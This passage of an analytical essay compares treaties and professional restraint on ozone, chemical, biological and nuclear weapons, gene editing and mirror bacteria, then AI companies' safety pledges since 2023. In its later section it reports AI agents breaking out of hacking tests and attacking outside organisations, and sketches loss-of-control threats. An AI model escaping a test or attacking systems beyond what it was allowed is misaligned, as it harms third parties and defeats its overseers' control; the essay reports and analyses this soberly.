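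Inspectors soon used the new methods successfully in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, all in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors tested this by measuring americium in plutonium samples. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical separation removes the americium that has already built up, so the amount found later shows how long ago the separation took place. About 5% of that form of plutonium decays in the first year and 13% within three, which makes material from different years easy to tell apart. The North Korean samples came from several operations, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from it. The government had made more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could say how much.

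North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993 and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision during negotiations with the United States and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads.

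Inspectors had detected the problem eleven years before North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the failure was in the response. Any member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it says its supreme interests are in danger. China would not support severe sanctions in the 1990s, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Early detection is useful only if other governments are willing to act on it and have an effective way to do so.

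A separate treaty, New START, limited the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. From 2011, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two countries exchanged data, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. A voluntary limit may still hold for a time, since building warheads is expensive, but without inspectors on the other's bases, each country must rely on satellites and other intelligence to confirm it. These are much better for counting missile silos than for counting the warheads on each missile.

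### How the four compare

| | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Cost of staying out | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Good for large releases, but can take years | Available for most uses by the 1990s | Lost trade and no money from the fund | Few firms in 1987, more since |
| **Biological weapons** | Poor | Other weapons | Very low | Many states, perhaps small groups |
| **Chemical weapons** | Good after use, fair for stocks | Other weapons | Limits on chemical trade | Many states and some groups |
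| **Nuclear weapons** | Good at declared sites, fair elsewhere | Protection by an ally | Limits on nuclear trade, sometimes sanctions | A few dozen states |

Detecting violations matters a great deal, but it was not enough in North Korea or Syria. The penalties for staying out of a treaty also depend on whether other governments will keep imposing them. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested weapons in 1998, and in 2008 won an exemption from the main restrictions on nuclear trade because the United States wanted India as a partner.

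Substitutes surely helped the ozone treaty succeed, but its rules also mattered, even though many people credit only cheap substitutes. DuPont, the American company that held a quarter of the CFC market, identified a leading replacement for its refrigerant by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Dialogue Earth argues that such inventions made political action easier because governments could point to economic benefits instead of waiting for scientific certainty. But DuPont largely stopped developing substitutes in the early 1980s, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it looked likely. The new refrigerant cost several times as much as the old one, so few customers would have chosen it without a rule.

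The CFC-11 episode is a second reason to doubt that substitutes alone were enough. By 2012 manufacturers had legal alternatives for making foam, and other firms were using them. Some manufacturers still went back to the banned chemical to save money, and stopped after the authorities enforced the ban. Similar chemicals used as feedstocks are exempt from the limits, and their emissions have continued, though the comparison is imperfect because feedstocks can be harder to replace than refrigerants.

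The Montreal Protocol was easier to negotiate in 1987 because there were few producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. But that does not explain why the treaty held as production spread, or why controls on nuclear weapons failed in several countries even though fewer actors could build them. North Korea alone defeated the nuclear treaty's purpose in its region, whereas a small producer that defied the ozone treaty could do only a small part of the damage.

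A more serious rival explanation is that the richest country had little reason to free ride. In U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimates that Barrett cites in *Environment and Statecraft*, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. With benefits that large, the American government didn't need a treaty to persuade it to cut its own emissions. The treaty's harder task was to bring in countries such as China and India, where most people had more urgent needs than protection from ultraviolet light and wanted affordable refrigerators. Both stayed out in 1987 and joined in the early 1990s, after the other members had created the fund. The trade restrictions took effect in the same period and substitutes were becoming available, so we can't tell from the timing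 how much each contributed.

The histories also show that self-interest can be enough for governments to accept a rule, without a prior change of conscience. Public concern came first in the case of ozone, but the later members joined largely for money and trade. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought them of little use to a country that had nuclear weapons, and Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons to avoid air strikes. Many governments accepted the nuclear treaty because they feared their neighbours, a motive distinct from the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Self-interest was less reliable at making states keep their commitments, and where a state hid a breach, the first evidence often came from one of its own citizens.

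## Case histories of individual conscience and professional restraint

The Soviet defectors could expose a secret weapons programme, but only after it had run for years. Other people have tried to stop a danger sooner, by keeping a discovery to themselves or refusing to take part. Their success depended largely on whether others could do the harm without them.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

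In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the energy would multiply. By 1935 he was urging British physicists to share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues in a few countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that the British physicists thought his reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

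The discovery of uranium fission, announced in January 1939, made the danger much more plausible. On 2 February Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He warned that fission might release neutrons and lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

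The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish to delay their papers. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support a ban on publication, and the editor of the main American physics journal was helping. When Szilard and his friends finally cabled Paris at the end of March, Joliot replied that he would publish.

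*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart gives several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement, and feared losing the money for his work on nuclear power if others published first. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had written.

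On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. The agreement had failed because one group refused to join, although most of the others were ready to keep it.

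Szilard had tried to make it easier for physicists to keep their results secret. Under his plan, they would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date of each paper but not print it, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. He later suggested paying young physicists who held back their work. These were sensible answers to free riding, but they could not make Joliot trust a dozen people whom he had no way of checking on.

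A second attempt in 1940 went much better. The American government still declined to impose secrecy, and an admiral told the scientists to censor themselves. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded a furious Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war.

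In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and proposed that his committee read every paper on fission before publication. He had no legal power, but within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject. German troops were then overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Congress turned the practice into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to disclose restricted nuclear data.

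Even this success was incomplete. Shortly before Breit's system took hold, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with bombs. The secrecy also drew attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project. Szilard had tried only to keep nuclear weapons from Hitler, not to prevent them altogether, and he helped persuade President Roosevelt to fund the research that led to the American bombs.

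### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

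Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. Nothing suggests that his departure slowed the work. Thousands of people remained at Los Alamos, and they tested a bomb less than seven months later.

Some of Rotblat's colleagues also had doubts. They too had joined out of fear of Germany, and he later asked why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought scientists with such doubts were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

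He could not try to persuade them at the time, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The two men agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was still in Poland. The secrecy that Szilard had wanted as a protection now prevented one scientist's objection from reaching the rest. Employees who resign from AI companies in protest can usually say so in public.

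Rotblat had more influence after the war. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some participants also advised their governments on treaties, so he probably did more for safety through rules than through his refusal. He was modest about the refusal, and wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

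### Arkhipov and Petrov

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet submarines approached Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to National Security Archive (2012), the captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. On 27 October American ships surrounded one submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The US government had described this signal to the Soviet government beforehand, but the captains later said that nobody had told them.

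Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on the Soviet submarine B-59, gives the best-known account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature was above 45°C, the batteries were almost flat and officers were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach headquarters and thought that war might already have begun. He ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Then he consulted the boat's deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

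Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crucial moment after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) reports his version, in which American aircraft flew low over the boat, dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

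Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and left out his own part. He said that Savitsky could have dived, believing he was under attack, but that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the boat. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. On another submarine, B-130, an officer warned the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters.

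The evidence suggests that Savitsky, the exhausted captain, misread the situation and that Arkhipov probably helped him see it correctly. Orlov describes only a consultation, whereas in a popular version three officers had to vote unanimously and Arkhipov alone voted no. Nobody can say how close Savitsky came to firing, but Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons.

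The second case took place in a bunker south of Moscow on the night of 25 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not believe the report. He told the Sun Journal he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess. According to RFE/RL, sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm, and Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

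Pavel Podvig (2022), who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces, accepts Petrov's account but doubts that he prevented a war. The computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. Its forces were meant to survive an attack and then retaliate, so the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missile would have been launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. If he is right, the system was safer than the popular story suggests, and Petrov's decision mattered less.

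Arkhipov's refusal could prevent a launch on B-59 because a launch needed several people to cooperate. Suppose that firing a weapon takes the agreement of three officers, and that under extreme stress each has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that they fire is 51%. If any one of the three could fire alone, it would be 99%. Secrecy about fission also needed everyone's cooperation, but there the requirement weakened a safeguard, because Joliot's refusal was enough to end the secrecy.

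A government can deliberately give a person with doubts the power to stop something, by requiring two people to turn keys or by fitting a lock that opens only with a code from headquarters. These rules don't cause anyone to have doubts, though, and armed forces tend to select people who follow orders without questioning them. In 1973 Harold Hering, a major training to launch American missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

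*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons. It concludes that individual judgment, often in disobedience of protocol, had prevented disaster several times, and that the world had been lucky. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how computer tests and worn-out chips produced false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980. These warnings led American bomber and missile crews to take alert measures.

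Getting through all 13 incidents is weak evidence that such a system is safe. If each had a 2% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, there would be a 77% chance of getting through all of them without one. If each had a 10% chance, there would still be a 25% chance. The actual outcome is therefore only about three times as likely at the lower figure, and either risk would be far too high for a danger that returns every few years. Podvig's doubts about Petrov also apply to some of the other incidents, so the true risk may have been lower than both figures.

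### The recombinant DNA moratorium

A profession can organise the restraint that Szilard had to arrange by letter and telegram. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

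In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

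They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They had not reached agreement by the last evening, when a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for injuries and that government agencies might regulate them if they failed to regulate themselves. According to several accounts of the meeting, this session helped produce a consensus the next morning, so fear of the law may have supported the norm before any specific law existed.

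The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, though many said they would comply. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance extending them to everyone doing this research there. Congress considered several bills to cover the whole country but passed none.

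Researchers began to breach the rules once they were competing to be first. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the gene for insulin used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved carrier, and faced few consequences beyond an uncomfortable Senate hearing. Three years later Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, went further by trying, without his university's approval, to treat two patients abroad with altered genes. The institutes withdrew some of his funding, and he lost his position as head of a division. Neither breach caused a wider disaster.

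Asilomar is the most encouraging case of professional restraint, but the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on the same few funders, and they lost little by pausing for seven months. They also expected to resume. The feared epidemics never came, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed most of the rules within a decade as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than Berg and others had thought. The moratorium shows that scientists will accept a short pause, but not whether they would have kept a permanent ban or whether one defector would have caused the harm they feared.

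### He Jiankui

The norm against editing human embryos for reproduction was widely shared, but it did not stop the first person determined to do it. A change made in an early embryo appears in nearly every cell of the child, including those that produce eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Many countries already prohibited it. China's health ministry had banned it in 2003, but the rule carried no specific criminal penalty.

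In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls were not at serious risk of infection from their father, who had HIV, because clinics can wash sperm to remove the virus. The edits also differed from the natural variant known to protect people, and some of the girls' cells may not carry them. A third child with an edited genome was born the following year.

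He knew about the norm and had drafted his own ethical principles. A Chinese court later found that he and his collaborators had forged an ethics certificate. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. A norm that works through reputation can fail this way even if almost everyone accepts it, because people who disapprove may think a private objection is enough and may not know whom else to tell.

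In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. A new civil code also requires researchers working on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect ethical limits.

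The scandal seems to have deterred others for a time. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called such work premature. By the end of 2025 no one else was known to have produced an edited child. Some of this restraint may have been due to the technique's poor safety rather than He's punishment. By then investors were funding American companies that hoped to make it safe enough to use.

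Society could recover from this breach because it affected only three children. They may live with the consequences for the rest of their lives and could pass the edits on to their own children, but the edits can't spread through a population as an infection can. A law that governments write only after a scientist breaks a norm would be useless against an organism that copies itself.

### Mirror-image bacteria

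The warning against mirror bacteria came at an earlier stage than any of these, well before anyone could build one. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria and funders to say that they would not support such work. Some of the people best placed to build a mirror cell, including Adamala and Glass, were giving up that goal. Unlike Joliot in 1939, they had no rival close enough to overtake them, and they could continue working on mirror molecules.

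The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports a good deal of research on synthetic cells, has ruled out funding mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants linked to mirror life. Glass is a rare example of a scientist who changed course and then asked for a rule to bind those who had not. He does not think voluntary restraint is enough, and has called for laws "to ensure nobody can" build mirror life.

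By late 2026 no binding international agreement prohibited mirror bacteria. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that year of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban that month, but describes joint limits only as a possibility.

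The Straits Times describes a practical proposal for companies that make DNA and RNA to screen orders for material that would help someone build a mirror organism. Screening would avoid relying on the customer's conscience, but every capable supplier would have to take part.

Deciding what to restrict is harder than it was in 1974, because some of the tools for making mirror molecules for medicines are also parts of a mirror cell. In 2022 a laboratory in Hangzhou reported a mirror enzyme that could make the long RNA strands found in a ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. A working mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. RBC-Ukraine lists limits on mirror ribosomes among the possible measures. A chemist who wants only better drugs has more to lose from such a limit than from a ban on mirror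 organisms, which nobody can build yet.

It is doubtful whether a mirror bacterium would survive well, and British scientific advisers quoted by KZ24 noted that its structure might also hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. Less than two years passed between the warning and the Singapore meeting. Nobody is known to have broken the norm in that time, though nobody had the means to break it completely.

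### The nuclear taboo

The longest period of restraint, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, involves the public as well as professionals. It is usually explained by deterrence, the fear of retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article and in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot explain all of it, because the United States also did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that could not retaliate in kind, such as North Vietnam. She found that American leaders increasingly saw nuclear weapons as morally different from other weapons, and that they expected outrage at home and abroad if they used one.

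Officials who saw the taboo against using nuclear weapons as an obstacle provide some of the best evidence that it existed. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained to colleagues that moral feeling was preventing the use of nuclear weapons, and said that they must try to break it down. It is harder to show that the taboo kept the weapons from being used, since Eisenhower's advisers also worried about alienating allies and about a shortage of suitable targets.

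Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the public's part of the argument in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. They randomly varied the conventional strike's chance and kept expected civilian deaths equal for both.

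| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Share who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| **90%** | about 19% |
| **70%** | about 39% |
| **45%** | about 51% |

When the two weapons were equally effective, four in five people avoided the nuclear one, so they did not see it as just another bomb. But about half chose it when it was twice as likely to work. Press and his co-authors concluded that most people judge nuclear weapons mainly by their consequences, whereas someone who holds a true taboo would refuse to weigh those consequences.

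*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented participants with a higher-stakes scenario, in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The president can either continue a ground invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of participants preferred the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48% preferred it when it would kill two million. Nearly 60% in each group said they would approve if the president dropped the bomb.

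Another group read about a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67% preferred it to the invasion. The gap of 11 percentage points between support for this bombing and for the nuclear attack roughly measures how much the nuclear weapon itself added to people's reluctance. This taboo has some effect, but it would rarely outweigh the wish to save 20,000 soldiers.

In later, related experiments, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable willingness to use nuclear weapons in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who repeated part of the Iran study in 2020, found that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing fell when the survey first prompted people to think about ethics or law. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that vivid information about what a nuclear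 explosion does to people also reduced support.

The public's reluctance to use nuclear weapons is real but easy to strengthen or weaken. A president who wanted to use one would describe the soldiers it might save, while opponents would describe the burns. The survey respondents were judging imaginary wars, and neither scenario included retaliation, which a government facing a nuclear-armed enemy would also have to consider.

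None of these surveys directly tests what leaders would do. In a 2018 study, Reid Pauly examined records of war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. He found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they had reasons to in the game, and attributed this partly to their concern for reputation. If the taboo is held mainly by officials, a few appointments could weaken it much faster than a change in public opinion would.

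### When restraint held without law

| Restraint | Who had to hold back | How long it lasted without a law | First breach and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission results, 1939** | A few laboratories in four countries | Weeks | Joliot's group published, and rival governments began research |
| **Fission results, 1940** | American physicists and journal editors | Until wartime secrecy rules replaced it | No serious breach known |
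| **Recombinant DNA** | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | About seven months, then funding rules | None known during the pause |
| **Edited embryos** | Many laboratories and clinics | About three years after the 2015 statement, in places with no criminal penalty | Three children with lasting changes |
| **Mirror bacteria** | A few laboratories so far | Nearly two years by late 2026 | None known |
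| **Nuclear weapons in war** | Nine states today | More than 80 years | None |

Restraint without law mostly held for short periods, in small groups whose members knew one another and didn't expect to gain much by breaking it. Group size mattered less than these other conditions in 1939, when the effort failed even though fewer people had to agree than in 1974. Joliot had money and a national project at stake, and nobody he trusted had asked him. Breit's committee succeeded a year later despite the same rivalries, during a war and with journal editors who could keep a paper out of print against its author's wishes.

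The non-use of nuclear weapons is a poor precedent for a norm that has to work without penalties. It is exceptional in having lasted for decades among bitter enemies, but a state that used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power would risk its own destruction. A biologist who builds a mirror bacterium in secret faces no comparable penalty unless governments create one.

In several of these cases the profession or the government replaced the norm with a rule, usually within a few years. Scientists' concern led to the rule in 1940 and 1975, but the rule that followed He Jiankui's announcement came only after the norm had been broken. If the first breach is irreversible, only a rule made beforehand helps, and that requires people to support it while the norm still appears to be working and a rule looks unnecessary.

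These cases are a biased sample, because historians notice a refusal when it is dramatic and someone survives to describe it. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for almost 40 years, and Rotblat's colleagues heard a false reason for his departure. Other officers may have stopped something dangerous and never mentioned it, in which case conscience prevents harm more often than the record suggests. But many people must also have had doubts and done their jobs anyway, and almost nobody writes their histories. The sample could therefore understate or overstate how often conscience prevents harm, and six professional and public norms chosen because they are famous can't show how often the next one will hold.

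## Evidence from AI companies and governments since 2023

Nobody knows how AI development will turn out, and people are trying individual conversion and institutional safeguards at the same time, sometimes inside the same company.

People who worry about irreversible harm from AI fear several dangers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon. Thieves might copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computers could then run the model, and nobody could recall the copy. Companies might also build systems more capable than people and lose control of them. One reckless developer could be enough in each case, which would make these single-actor thresholds. The harm could also be cumulative, if firms and governments hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can't take them back.

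People disagree widely about how likely such harm is. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He sells the technology, so he has reasons to exaggerate its power and to play down its dangers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, has long dismissed such fears.

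Loss of control became less hypothetical in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that pursue a task with little supervision, when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Neither company had intended the harm, which was limited.

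### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights, but they faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

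*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half. This is worrying because the theft of weights is one of the few harms on the list that nobody could undo. But the scores measure disclosure, and a company with excellent security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the eleven also mostly build products on other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

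Selection could explain much of the difference between companies. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI systems. They may have been more careful from the start, or had more staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did differently because of a commitment. They also criticise the White House scheme for having no way to monitor compliance, which Responsible Care also lacked in its early years.

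At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the plans that 12 companies had published after the summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Because they rate only written plans, the scores cannot prove that a company is careless or that it would follow its plan when doing so became expensive.

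### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made its own promise of this kind eight months before Seoul, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

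Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but unclear results persuaded few people. The Magdeburg groups had also failed to cooperate when they did not know where the threshold lay.

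Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. The third was that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept its pledge by defining easy safeguards for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

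Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also makes a more general argument about free riding. The company says that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models.

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance a year of causing an irreversible disaster, for a combined risk of 9.6%. If one stops, the risk falls to 7.8%. But if the other four respond by taking slightly more risk, 2.5% a year each, the combined risk goes back to 9.6%. Nobody has measured whether rivals would react this way, and a pause might instead make them more cautious by showing that a competitor took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it.

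Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. The policy requires no delay in a close race against careless rivals, the situation many people fear most. In April, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

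The commitment to match careful competitors is an offer to cooperate if everyone else does. If every leading developer made the same offer, they would face something close to a coordination game. But each would need reliable evidence about safeguards that the others keep private, and one careless company would release all the others from their promises.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of deceit, but a pledge the company could revise was never a binding safeguard. Anthropic published version 3.4 in July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the revisions strengthened outside scrutiny, but employees or customers who relied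 on the original pledge had no way to enforce it.

The pledge still had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, which it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The account of the policy's influence is Anthropic's own, and legislators had other advisers. But if that account is even partly right, the policy may have mattered more as a model for legislation than as a restraint on Anthropic.

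### The pauses of 2026

After the attacks by their agents, the same companies stopped some of their work that summer, though no law required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

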